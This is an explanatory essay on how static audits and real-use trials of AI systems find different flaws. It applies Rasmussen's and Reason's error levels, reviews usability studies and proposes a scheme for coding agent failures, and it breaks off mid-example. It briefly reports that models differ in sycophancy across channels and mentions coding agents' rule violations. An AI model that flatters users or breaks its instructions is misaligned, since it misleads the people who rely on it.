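# What static audits of AI models miss and what trials in real use find

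## Static audits, trials in use and three levels of error

People who assess an artificial intelligence (AI) model try to find out whether it does its job and what harm it may do in the process. They use two broad methods. In a static audit, they judge the system without watching it in use, either by checking its documents against a checklist or by scoring its answers to fixed questions. In a deployed-use trial, the system carries out a multi-step task, or helps a person carry one out, under the conditions of real use, and each step affects the next.

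Static audits and trials in use differ in what the assessor can observe. For example, after a static audit of an assistant that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, the assessor has a description of the training data, a list of known risks and perhaps a few hundred scored answers. After a trial, the assessor has a log, which is the full record of a run with its inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls (requests to other software) and outputs. The assessor also has their own notes on what the nurses did, such as which warnings they ignored and which questions they had to type twice.

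Both words in "static audit" are also used in other senses. Software engineers call a check static if it doesn't involve running the program. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) follows this usage and classes every test with actual inputs as dynamic. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, would then be dynamic, since the model has to run. Here it counts as a static audit because its author sets the inputs in advance and no answer changes the next question. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) extends the word "audit" to the continuous monitoring of systems after release, which is close to the opposite of a static audit.

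### From documents to live operation

Most practical methods fall between a desk review and ordinary use. Several concern agents, which are models that act through tools over several steps and are run by surrounding software called a scaffold.

| Method | What the assessor observes | How it differs from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Descriptions of the model, its data, its safeguards and its purpose | Nobody runs the system |
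| Fixed benchmark | Answers to questions that an author wrote in advance | No answer has consequences |
| Sandboxed agent test | A whole run, with tool calls and their results, in a closed copy of a working environment | Tools, data and often the user are stand-ins |
| Replay of real traffic | A new model's responses to conversations that people had with an earlier one | The people cannot react to the new responses |
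| Trial with users | People at work with the system, and how their tasks turn out | The assessor picks the people and usually the tasks |
| Live operation | Logs, complaints and incidents from ordinary use | Not at all, but the assessor controls little and learns only what someone records |

The table's order is rough because the methods differ both in whether their steps affect one another and in whether their conditions are real. A sandboxed test has steps that affect one another, but not real conditions. A replay uses real users' messages, but those users were answering a different model, so their later messages may make no sense as replies to the new one. Neither method meets the full definition of a deployed-use trial, but both go well beyond a static audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides testing into only three levels.

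*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, also lists red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), using a language model as a judge, and auditing tool use. These are ways to choose inputs or score outputs, and assessors can combine them with almost any row of the table except the first.

The choice of method is also limited by the assessor's access. A developer's own staff can usually inspect the model's internals and its training, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, whereas outside researchers can often see only the inputs and outputs of the public product. The cheaper methods in the table are therefore not always easier for outsiders to use. An outsider may find it easier to recruit twenty users than to obtain the documents for a thorough review.

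### Model, system and use

A test of an AI model can easily be mistaken for a test of the whole system. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, and it is only one part of the system people use. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) lists the parts for assistants in public places: models, prompts, templates, gateways, language paths, human review and the deployment context. If a template cuts off the end of long questions, the system can fail even though the model is sound.

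The way a prompt reaches a model may also affect how the model responds. Benchmark authors usually send their questions through an API, an interface for software, while the public uses a chat window. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) cites a comparison of the two channels over conversations of several turns, in which models differed in how readily they contradicted the user and in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The paper argues that web search and other additions may widen such differences.

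Errors can also arise from how people use the system. A user may misread a correct answer and get no benefit from it, or check a mediocre one and avoid most of the harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies this to deliberate misuse. It proposes measuring what a person and an AI can do together on a malicious task, whereas most current tests score the model's output in isolation. Results from such a test can differ between users even if the software is unchanged.

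### Flaws, failures and the single scored answer

A flaw is a standing defect in a system, and a failure is an event in which that defect shows. Avižienis and colleagues call the defect a fault and allow "flaw" as another name for it. In their account, a fault lies dormant until some input, its activation pattern, puts part of the system into a wrong state. A failure follows only if the wrong state affects the service the user receives. Often it does not, for instance because the system overwrites the bad value first, so a system can carry a flaw for years without failing.

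People can disagree about the standard for deciding whether an event counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that parts of the US justice system use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Better observation would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as a flaw.

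Now suppose a shop runs an assistant that can look up orders and pay refunds within 30 days of delivery. Asked on a benchmark whether a customer may return a kettle after 40 days, it says no, and scores full marks. The same assistant may have at least three flaws that this question leaves dormant:

- In a conversation about two orders, it carries the delivery date of the first over to the second and pays a refund that is not due. The flaw depends on a sequence of steps.
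- A customer writes that the kettle "came last month", and the assistant takes this for less than 30 days without checking. The flaw depends on a user who is vaguer than the author of the test.
- The order database times out, the assistant reads the empty reply as "no earlier refund", and the customer gets the money twice. The flaw depends on live conditions, and a test with no database has no timeouts.

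Flaws of this sort are common in ordinary software. Avižienis and colleagues class most of the development faults that remain in large, complex programs as elusive, meaning that engineers struggle to reproduce the rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that activate them. For conversational AI, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) distinguishes behaviour that becomes worrying only through repetition from behaviour that appears only after several turns. For example, forty flattering replies in a row to a person in distress are worrying, though each might be acceptable on its own.

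A static test can still catch an error that its author suspects. A benchmark author who suspects the mix-up of dates can write out the whole conversation about two orders and ask for the next step. This fixed test will catch the flaw. But the author cannot write out problems that nobody foresaw, or situations that the assistant would have got itself into by its own earlier steps.

Trials also miss errors. If the shop's written instructions give the wrong refund period for Norway, a trial without a Norwegian customer will miss the mistake, though a careful reader would find it in a minute. Engineers use the word "coverage" for how well the situations in an assessment represent those the system will meet in use. A trial in real conditions can have poor coverage if it is small or if its participants are all alike.

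### Skill, rule and knowledge

So far, flaws have been sorted by what triggers them. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers a way to sort them by the kind of mental work that goes wrong. This approach goes back to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished three levels of human performance in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He was concerned with the operators of large automated plants, who do routine work most days but must sometimes handle a situation that no designer foresaw.

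At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and then acts without conscious control. The standard example is riding a bicycle, and few cyclists can explain how they stay upright. At the rule-based level, the person follows a stored procedure, which they may have worked out earlier or learnt from somebody else. A cook following a recipe works at this level and can normally say which rule applies. At the knowledge-based level, no known rule fits, so the person has to set an explicit goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trying them out or by reasoning from a mental model of how the thing works. An example is trying to find out why the lights have failed in an unfamiliar holiday house.

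Moving between levels can be hard. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, and the reactor core suffered serious damage. Rasmussen quotes the operators' testimony to Congress that they had gone through several procedures looking for the right one, and that nobody had written one for what was happening. They were looking for a rule when they needed to reason about the plant.

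The levels describe whoever performs the task, not the task itself, and for Rasmussen much depends on the person's training, attention, intentions and expectations. Baking the same bread is rule-based work for a beginner with a recipe and mostly skill-based for a baker, until the oven breaks down and the baker has to think too. A task can therefore be called "knowledge-based" only for a particular performer. This matters more when an AI agent does part of the work, because a tax return may be routine for the accountant and baffling for the client, and we can't infer from either which level applies to the agent. A theory of goal-directed human beings is also not enough by itself to establish whether the levels fit a model at all.

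### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason turned the levels into a classification of errors. His *Understanding adverse events* (1995) first separates errors of execution, where the plan was good but the action went wrong, from errors of planning, where the action went to plan but the plan was wrong. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out the resulting scheme with cases.

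Errors of execution are skill-based and take two forms, slips and lapses. A slip is an action not carried out as intended, such as pressing the wrong switch. A lapse is a failure of memory. In one HSE case, a tanker driver broke off to answer a telephone, came back and drove away with the hose still attached.

Mistakes are errors of planning, in which people do the wrong thing believing it is right. In a rule-based mistake, someone chooses the wrong known procedure, applies it wrongly or fails to use it. HSE describes an operator who had learnt that a tank took 30 minutes to fill. The pipe had since been widened, but he dismissed the high-level alarms because he thought the tank could not be full yet, and it overflowed. A knowledge-based mistake comes from a wrong or incomplete understanding of an unfamiliar situation, as when the guest in the holiday house looks for a blown fuse while the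 whole street is dark. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says mistakes are harder to detect than slips because it is often unclear what a good plan would have been.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as speeding because one is late. Few violations are sabotage. HSE observes that most people who break a rule at work are trying to get the job done.

These categories depend on what the person meant to do, which may not be clear from the act itself. A photograph from a speed camera shows a car at 50 in a 30 zone. The driver's foot may have slipped, or the driver may have forgotten the sign, mistaken the road for one with a higher limit, or been in a hurry. HSE warns that some errors don't fit a single category. Classifying errors is still worthwhile because the remedies differ. Training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design makes them less likely.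 Training in good procedures does help against mistakes.

### How many flaws, or which ones?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's results in pre-release tests and its behaviour in real use. The term doesn't specify what that difference consists of. Assessors who use one method might simply find more flaws than assessors who use another, or they might find different ones.

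Comparing the number of flaws revealed by a static audit and a trial does not show whether they revealed the same ones. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each method reveals six. They could reveal the same six, in which case the second assessment only confirms the first, or they could overlap in only two and together reveal all ten.

Running more test cases helps when a method is unlikely to reveal a flaw, but not when it is unable to. If a flaw shows in a proportion p of independent test cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a flaw that shows once in a thousand conversations, 300 conversations give a chance of about 26 per cent, and 3,000 give about 95 per cent. A test without a database cannot produce the double refund that follows a database timeout, so p is zero and the chance of seeing the flaw stays at zero however many questions are asked.

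Totals are also misleading because assessors report false alarms, which are problems that cause no trouble in use. One list may be longer than another only because it contains more false alarms.

Rasmussen's levels provide a definite way to distinguish the kinds of flaw each method finds, and Fu, Salvendy and Turley used them this way to compare expert inspection of an interface with user testing. In such a comparison, a flaw's level is that of the error it leads the user to make. For example, a badly placed button makes slips more likely, and a misleading picture of how the system works makes knowledge-based mistakes more likely. The comparison then tests whether, leaving aside false alarms, the two methods find flaws that lead to errors at different levels.

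## What expert inspection and user testing each found

A software company can look for faults in an interface by having experts inspect it against a list of design principles (heuristic evaluation) or by watching representative users attempt set tasks (user testing). Researchers have compared the two methods since the early 1990s, mostly by counting the problems each found. Fu, Salvendy and Turley, in *Effectiveness of user testing and heuristic evaluation as a function of performance classification* (2002), also sorted the problems by Rasmussen's three levels.

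### Thirty-nine problems in one program

Fu and colleagues studied a web-based program. All their evaluators started from the same scenarios, which are descriptions of tasks that a user might want to carry out. Some evaluators watched users work through the scenarios, while others, who were human-factors experts, inspected the interface themselves. Between them they identified 39 distinct problems. According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy that summarised the study for practitioners, heuristic evaluation brought up 87 per cent of the problems and user testing 54 per cent, and the two lists had 41 per cent in common. In whole problems, that comes to:

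| Who found the problem | Number | Share of all 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 18 | 46% |
| Both groups | 16 | 41% |
| Observers of user tests only | 5 | 13% |

The inspectors therefore listed 34 problems and the observers listed 21. Any problems that both groups overlooked are missing from these counts, so the total of 39 different problems is a minimum.

Inspectors found many more problems in total, including significantly more of those that lead to skill-based and rule-based errors, but observers found significantly more of those that lead to knowledge-based errors. In Human Factors International's on-screen examples, a flashing or moving element that draws the eye away from the task leads to skill-based errors, and a screen that doesn't make clear that the program is waiting for the user to do something leads to rule-based errors.

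The proposed explanation is that experts understand well how programs behave and find it hard to imagine not understanding. For example, an expert who sees a button marked "Archive" in an email program knows that archiving keeps the message, and notices no problem. A newcomer may believe that the button sends the message to the company's records department, and avoid it for months. To predict this, the expert would have to think of that particular misunderstanding among all the possible ones. Users also form and revise their understanding of a program as they use it, so many of these problems only appear partway through a task, when the next step isn't the one they expected.

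Skill-based and rule-based problems are easier to write down in advance. Psychologists have long studied attention and perception, human-factors courses teach their findings, and design checklists draw on them. An inspector with such a checklist knows to look for distracting movement and easily missed steps, because these trip up almost anyone.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The inspectors missed only five problems in the whole study, so the observers found at most five more distinct knowledge-based problems than the inspectors did, in a single program. A statistical test on counts per evaluator could still give a clear result. Human Factors International doesn't report the number of evaluators or how problems were sorted into levels, and both affect how strong the evidence is.

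*Usability evaluation of Web page design*, a doctoral thesis that Salvendy supervised at Purdue University, provides some support. It tested the same hypotheses as part of three experiments with 102 subjects in all. As predicted, inspection did better on rule-based problems and user testing on knowledge-based ones. On skill-based problems, the inspectors' lead was only "suggestively significant", which presumably means it fell short of the usual threshold. The thesis is not an independent replication, since Salvendy had a part in both projects and they may share data.

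### Who is ahead on numbers

In an earlier comparison at Hewlett-Packard, inspectors also found more problems than user testing did. Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, studied a pre-release version of HP-VUE, a graphical interface to UNIX. Four interface specialists inspected it over two weeks, alongside their other work. A human-factors professional ran a user test with six people who used PCs regularly but didn't know UNIX. The participants spent about three hours learning the program and two hours on ten tasks. Two teams of three software engineers also inspected the program. One team used a set of 62 guidelines, and the other used a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task step by step and compare what the program does with what a user would want and know.

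After removing duplicates within each group, the researchers had 206 problems. The specialists found 105, the user test produced 31, and each team of engineers found 35. The specialists also took far less time, about 35 person-hours against 199 for the user test. But no single specialist found more than 42 problems, so the long list depended on having several specialists.

Problems from the user test also tended to be rated as more serious. Seven people rated every problem from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical). More than half of the problems from the user test fell in the most severe third, compared with about a quarter of the specialists' problems. The least severe third included 52 of the specialists' problems and two from the user test. Jeffries and colleagues admit that their raters may have been biased, because the tester wrote phrases such as "users had trouble" that made it easy to tell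 which reports came from the user test.

User testing found one flaw when a test user accidentally deleted their home directory, the folder for a user's own files, and could no longer log in. Jeffries and colleagues doubted that any general guideline or walkthrough task would have led an evaluator to this problem. It was hard to foresee because the damage only showed when the user next tried to log in. The flaw doesn't fit the division by levels very neatly, since an accidental deletion sounds more like a slip than a misunderstanding.

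In *Damaged Merchandise?* (1998), Gray and Salzman reviewed this study and four other influential comparisons, and concluded that all five had serious weaknesses as experiments. Their main complaint about the Hewlett-Packard study is that it was too small. Each team of engineers counts as one evaluator, and a single professional ran the whole user test. In groups this small, one unusually good or bad evaluator, whom they call a "wildcard", can decide the outcome. The Hewlett-Packard researchers also did not match the problems across groups, so the 206 may include the same problem more than once, and the overlap between the specialists and the user test is unknown.

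In another of the five studies, user testing found more significant problem areas than inspection did. Karat, Campbell and Fiegel (1992) randomly assigned 48 people to test or inspect two office packages, each with a word processor, a spreadsheet and graphics. For each package, six people took part in user tests, six did walkthroughs alone, and six pairs did walkthroughs together, using both scenarios and guidelines. The user tests found 21 significant problem areas that the walkthroughs missed, and the walkthroughs found only three that the tests missed. Karat and colleagues nevertheless called the methods complementary, which Gray and Salzman say their own data contradict. Gray and Salzman rate this study's design highest of the five, but note that interface specialists ran the user tests while a mixture of users, developers and specialists did the walkthroughs, so who took part may explain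 part of the difference.

Desurvire, Kondziela and Atwood (1992) had 18 users try a prototype and compared the results with those of six groups of three inspectors, who had only paper flowcharts of the tasks. Each group was made up of interface specialists, software engineers or non-experts, and used either heuristic evaluation or a cognitive walkthrough. The same three engineers did both kinds of inspection. The specialists doing heuristic evaluation named five of the problems that had made users fail a task, and those doing the walkthrough named three. Desurvire and colleagues reported this kind of gap as "almost twice as many". Gray and Salzman counted 57 claims that treat a difference between two numbers as real, and decided that they could not safely conclude anything from the study.

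Muller, Dayton and Root (1993) reanalysed four comparisons, including these three, using other measures, such as the number of problem classes found per hour, the cost per problem and the likelihood of finding severe problems. Neither user testing nor inspection by professionals did consistently better. This isn't surprising, since the studies differed in the software, the tasks and the evaluators' skill, and often didn't describe what the experts did.

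### How far the lists overlap

Only studies that matched problems across methods can show how far the lists overlap. In *Complementarity and Convergence of Heuristic Evaluation and Usability Test* (2002), Law and Hvannberg evaluated a prototype website for universities to exchange teaching materials. They inspected it themselves, then worked with their teams to test it with ten users in Iceland and Switzerland, who each attempted 12 tasks while thinking aloud. Inspection found 43 problems and testing found 39, with 19 in common. The effort was again very unequal, as inspection took nine hours and testing about 200.

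Law and Hvannberg also separated major problems from minor ones. Of the 40 major problems, 15 appeared only in the user tests and nine only in the inspection. Of the 23 minor ones, five appeared only in the tests and 15 only in the inspection. Law and Hvannberg graded the problems themselves, and the two lists were not independent because the same two people inspected the site and administered the tests.

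Maguire and Isherwood (2019), in *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods*, recruited 16 people for each method and had them evaluate two commercial websites. The inspectors reported 166 distinct problems, and the user tests revealed 36. Only 9 per cent of all the problems were on both lists. Problems from user testing were slightly more severe on average, at 2.02 against 1.71 on a scale with four grades of problem.

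Gray and Salzman describe a much smaller overlap in a case study by John and Mashyna (1997). A cognitive walkthrough produced 18 problems that user testing could have revealed, and user testing produced 37 that the walkthrough could have revealed. The two lists had two problems in common.

| Comparison | Inspection only | Both | Testing only | Share of the testing list that inspectors also found |
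|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu, Salvendy and Turley | 18 | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| Law and Hvannberg | 24 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Maguire and Isherwood | about 149 | about 17 | about 19 | about 47% |
| John and Mashyna | 16 | 2 | 35 | 5% |

Inspectors therefore anticipated between a twentieth and three quarters of the problems that user tests revealed. Part of this range probably comes from differences in where people looked. Fu and colleagues gave inspectors and users the same scenarios, which steered both towards the same parts of the program. Maguire and Isherwood's inspectors explored the websites freely while the users kept to their tasks, so an inspector could report a fault on a page that no user opened. Such a fault counts as "inspection only", although user testing might have revealed it with one more task.

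### Evaluators who disagree with each other

Even two people who use the same method produce different lists of problems. Researchers call this the evaluator effect, and it complicates any claim about overlap between methods. Law and Hvannberg's two inspectors, working separately on the same website, had 15 problems in common out of 43, or 35 per cent. Inspection and user testing had 19 in common out of 63, or 30 per cent, so the two methods agreed almost as well as the two inspectors did. The inspectors had different backgrounds, and one knew the website much better than the other, but such differences are not unusual.

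Observers of user tests disagree too, even about the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped test sessions and detected 93 problems between them. All four detected only 20 per cent of these, and 46 per cent were each found by a single evaluator. Agreement was better on severe problems. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a shorter report on the study, reports that all four evaluators detected 41 per cent of them. But when each evaluator picked the ten most severe problems, no problem appeared on all four lists. Evaluators still have to notice each difficulty and decide that the interface caused it, even though user testing is often described as objective because the users' difficulties are real.

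Expert predictions of how people will perform can vary even more. Nielsen and Phillips (1993) asked usability specialists to estimate how long users would need for certain tasks. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 108 per cent of the average estimate among specialists who had only written specifications, and 52 per cent among those who could use working prototypes. It was 17 per cent of the average for the times real users took. Gray and Salzman accept that the estimates varied greatly, but doubt that the study had enough participants to show that prototypes helped.

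Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two methods find different kinds of flaw. If an evaluator finds ten new problems using a second method, another evaluator using the first method might have found ten new ones too. To show that the method matters, researchers have to compare the differences between methods with the differences between evaluators, which takes many more evaluators than most of these studies had.

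### False alarms

Gray and Salzman object to counting every reported problem as a success, because such a count includes false alarms and leaves out the problems the method missed.

Bailey, Allan and Raiello (1992) tried to separate real problems from false alarms by fixing the reported problems and timing users. They used MANTEL, a telephone-enquiry program in which heuristic evaluation had found 29 problems. Five groups of five users each tried a different version. One group had the original program, and another had a version with all 29 problems fixed. For the other three versions, the researchers fixed only the problems they had seen the previous group have: two problems, then two more, then one more. The version with the first two fixes improved on the original, and no other version did better, even the one with all 29 fixes. In a second experiment they built a graphical version, for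 which heuristic evaluation produced 43 suggested changes. Again the first two fixes from user testing helped, and neither the later fixes nor the full set of 43 improved it further.

Gray and Salzman infer that heuristic evaluation may produce many more false alarms than real problems. That conclusion needs some care because, as they say, Bailey and colleagues measured only total task time, and a confusing label can annoy people without slowing them down much. With five users per version, the experiments could also easily have missed a small gain. Judged by task time alone, user testing would have produced many false alarms too. In the first experiment, observers saw five problems trouble users, but fixing the last three made no measurable difference. In the second, the same was true of four out of six.

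Whether an unconfirmed problem is a false alarm may also depend on who took part in the test. Nielsen, who helped to develop heuristic evaluation, reported a case in which a user test confirmed 17 of the 40 core problems that inspectors had found. He argued that the other 23 were still problems, but that these particular users could not have revealed them. For example, a warning that differs from the normal display only in colour won't trouble a test group if everyone in it sees colours normally. Gray and Salzman have some sympathy with this argument, but an inspector could use it to defend almost any false alarm.

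Many researchers judge other methods against user testing. Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir (2006), in *Heuristic evaluation*, describe recent research as an effort to improve heuristic evaluation "with respect to user testing". But if a problem counts as real only when a user test reveals it, user testing cannot miss a problem or raise a false alarm, even if the test is poor.

Some of the confusion and frustration in Law and Hvannberg's user tests may have come from the test itself, which made people switch roles and log in and out more often than necessary. Law and Hvannberg also point out that some problems affected only one user in ten, and that people may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. The user tests in these comparisons were closer to real use than an inspection, but most were short sessions on tasks that somebody else had chosen.

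False alarms could reverse Fu and colleagues' overall result. If all 21 problems from the user tests were real and 13 of the 18 problems that only the inspectors reported were false alarms, each method would have found 21 real problems. With more than 13 false alarms, user testing would have found more real problems than inspection.

### What remains of the difference in kind

This objection does less to weaken the result on knowledge-based problems, because removing false alarms from the inspectors' list can't reduce the observers' lead at that level and may increase it. The inspectors' lead at the other two levels is more vulnerable. The totals show that it must be between 14 and 18 problems, a good deal more than five, but all of it comes from problems that the user tests did not confirm.

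Another concern is how the problems were sorted into levels, because Gray and Salzman warn that people who sort problems may be influenced by the method that found them. For example, if an online shop shows no message after the customer pays, an observer might write that the user thought the order had failed and paid again, which sounds like a misunderstanding and so like a knowledge-based problem. An inspector might describe the same flaw as a missing confirmation message, which sounds like a missing signal and so like a rule-based problem. Law and Hvannberg noticed that inspectors described shared problems in more general terms than test users did. If whoever sorted the 39 problems relied on such descriptions, some of the difference between levels may come from wording.

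Other studies found a similar pattern without using Rasmussen's levels. Yen and Bakken (2009), in *A Comparison of Usability Evaluation Methods*, evaluated a web-based tool for scheduling nurses' shifts. Experts found more problems with general interface design, while nurses thinking aloud revealed more obstacles to completing the task. At Hewlett-Packard, about a quarter of all the problems were inconsistencies between parts of the interface, but only 6 per cent of those from the user test were. An expert who examines many screens can easily notice when two of them use different words for the same thing, whereas a user with one task may never see both.

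Inspectors can, however, notice the parts of a system that users misunderstand. The hardest task in Law and Hvannberg's tests was to offer a live course through the website. Six users attempted it, all became frustrated, and three failed because they couldn't understand the terms or the structure of the online form. This looks like a knowledge-based difficulty, yet 19 of the 43 problems the inspectors found were on the pages for offering materials, about the same proportion as in the user tests. The inspectors had found where the trouble was, even if they could not have predicted each user's misunderstanding.

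The evidence therefore best supports the modest claim that user testing reveals some obstacles that competent inspectors overlook, and that misunderstandings are probably common among them. The exact division by level rests on the work of a single research group. The finding that inspection is cheap and reveals many minor problems has better support than that division, though Karat and colleagues' result shows that inspection doesn't always find more problems than user testing.

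Fu and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the exact division. They recommend inspecting first and fixing what the inspectors find, so that simple faults don't distract users in the later tests. If a redesign changes only icons or layout, they think inspection may be enough. If it changes the structure of the software or a complicated sequence of steps, they recommend testing with users.

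## Sorting AI failures by level of error

Rasmussen's three levels describe people, so assessors can apply them unchanged to people who work with an AI system. Applying them to an AI agent's own errors is an analogy, and assessors need a log that shows the agent's goal at each step. Even with a good log, some failures fit two levels and others fit none.

### Two performers

An accountant who prepares tax returns with an agent's help can make errors at three levels. She makes a skill-based error if she means to approve one client's return and clicks on another's. She makes a rule-based error if she gives a company's return the quick check that suits an individual's. She makes a knowledge-based error if she believes the agent looked up this year's tax rates when they came from its training data. An assessor can watch her work and ask her afterwards what she was trying to do. *A New Era in Human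 Factors Engineering* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on how large AI models may change the study and prevention of human error, but it adds no counts of errors at each level.

The agent can err on the same return, for instance by using last year's rate. If the accountant then signs the return because she trusts the figure, both have made errors, possibly at different levels. Coders therefore need to record whose error they are coding before they choose a level.

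For an agent, "intention" and "understanding" have to refer to something visible in the log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt human-factors methods in this way. They sort an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and they stress that these labels describe outputs and behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) also draws on human error theory, but uses its own layers (knowledge, reasoning and complexity) instead of copying the human ones. The three levels allow a similar translation:

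| Level | A person's error | An agent's error, as the log shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Right intention, wrong action | The agent wrote down a correct plan and then sent a different action |
| Rule-based | Known procedure wrongly chosen, misapplied or left out | A procedure in the instructions, or one the agent had used earlier in the run, covered the case, and the agent chose another, misapplied it or left it out |
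| Knowledge-based | Unfamiliar situation misunderstood | No such procedure covered the case, and the agent acted on a wrong or incomplete account of it |

These levels don't fully carry over from people to language models. People do skill-based work without conscious control, but a language model generates routine and unusual steps by the same process. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, points out that the levels only suit experienced people, because novices have few rules and may lack the understanding for knowledge-based work. Outsiders rarely know what a model has practised in training, so they can only count a rule as "known" if it appears somewhere in the log.

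### Why a score has no level

Panko doubts that anyone can tell from a wrong formula whether its author was following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. This is his main objection, and it applies to any study of finished work. Rasmussen and Jensen watched experienced electricians while they looked for faults, but most research on spreadsheet errors starts from completed spreadsheets.

In an experiment he ran with Halverson, three people added expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them. One researcher classified this as a logic error and the other as a mechanical error, such as a typing slip. They settled on "mechanical" after discussion, but the spreadsheets were consistent with either explanation. This was their only disagreement, though their scheme didn't require them to separate rule-based errors from knowledge-based ones.

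Finished work also distorts how common each kind of error seems. Panko cites Allwood (1984), who observed students solving mathematical problems. The students made 327 errors, about 60 per cent of them errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation. They noticed and corrected 83 per cent of those as they worked, so errors of execution made up only 29 per cent of the errors in their final answers. Skipped steps made up 9 per cent of all errors, but the students noticed none of them, so these also made up 29 per cent of the final errors.

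A benchmark score contains even less information than a spreadsheet. It shows that the agent failed but not how, so an assessor cannot assign the failure a level. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have sent a malformed reply that the agent didn't check.

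Reading only the final steps of a run is not enough to classify its failure either. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on a benchmark that scores only the final state of the computer. In half the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the median run showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. An annotator who starts reading at the first outward sign of trouble will often miss the error that caused it.

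### A coding procedure

The procedure below combines Reason's definitions with rules from studies that coded agent failures. Its parts have been useful elsewhere, but the combination is a proposal.

An agent's log must contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, everything the tools returned, the reasoning the model wrote, the actions it sent and any errors in the scaffold. Ezell and colleagues also want the exact version of the system and the state of each tool before and after use. For a person, the coder needs a screen recording and either the person's comments while working or a short interview straight afterwards. Interviewing an agent can't replace its log, because the model would generate a new explanation instead of recalling its earlier reasoning.

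The coder then asks:

1. Which error led to the failure? Take the earliest one that the performer did not correct and whose effects reached the outcome.
2. Did the performer make it? If a tool broke or the task description was wrong, record that and stop.
3. Did the performer knowingly break a rule or an instruction? If so, code a violation and stop.
4. Was the intention right? If the performer meant to do the right thing and did something else, the error is skill-based.
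5. Was there a known rule for the situation? If so, the error is rule-based.
6. Was the situation outside the performer's understanding? If so, the error is knowledge-based. Write down the false belief and the line of the log where it first appears.
7. If the log doesn't answer these questions, code "cannot tell".

Researchers differ on which error to code. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) codes the first part of the task that went wrong and ignores errors that the agent corrected itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) codes the error that best explains the outcome, even if others came before it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the earliest fault in 88 failed runs in which people had already marked the decisive step. In 37 of them, the earliest fault came before that step. The same run could therefore get a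 different level depending on the convention.

At least two people should code each failure separately. They shouldn't know whether an audit or a trial revealed it. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. If they agree on 80 of 100 failures, and each labels 60 as rule-based, 30 as knowledge-based and 10 as skill-based, then P_e = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and κ = 0.34/0.54, or about 0.63.

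Kappa can mislead when a label is rare. If two coders each mark two of 100 failures as slips but choose different ones, they agree on 96 per cent of the cases, yet κ is about −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a model that judged coding agents agreed well with human annotators on one kind of violation (0.85) but scored about zero on two kinds that hardly ever occurred. Assessors should therefore report the raw agreement and the number of cases at each level alongside kappa.

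Studies with other coding schemes give some idea of how closely annotators will agree. Li and colleagues began with agreement of about 0.3 to 0.4. After they clarified their definitions, two people reached between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on what they were coding. In *Sentry* (2026), two annotators reached 0.82 to 0.89, but they only had to judge three broad labels. Annotators can also disagree about where the error occurred. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people chose the same point of failure in 74 per cent of 536 cases.

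Replacing human coders with models is cheaper but riskier. Two models in *BenchTrace* (2026) had agreement scores of only 0.23 to 0.64 on the type of failure, depending on the task. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model agreed with people on 88 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54. Zhao and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 to 0.94 between two people, but those people were checking a draft written by a model, which may have made their answers more similar.

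### Three cases

In a **skill-based** error, the plan is right but the action doesn't match it. For example, an airline customer asks an agent to move her flight on 3 May. The agent finds two bookings and writes that it will change the one for 3 May, but then sends the request with the other booking's number.

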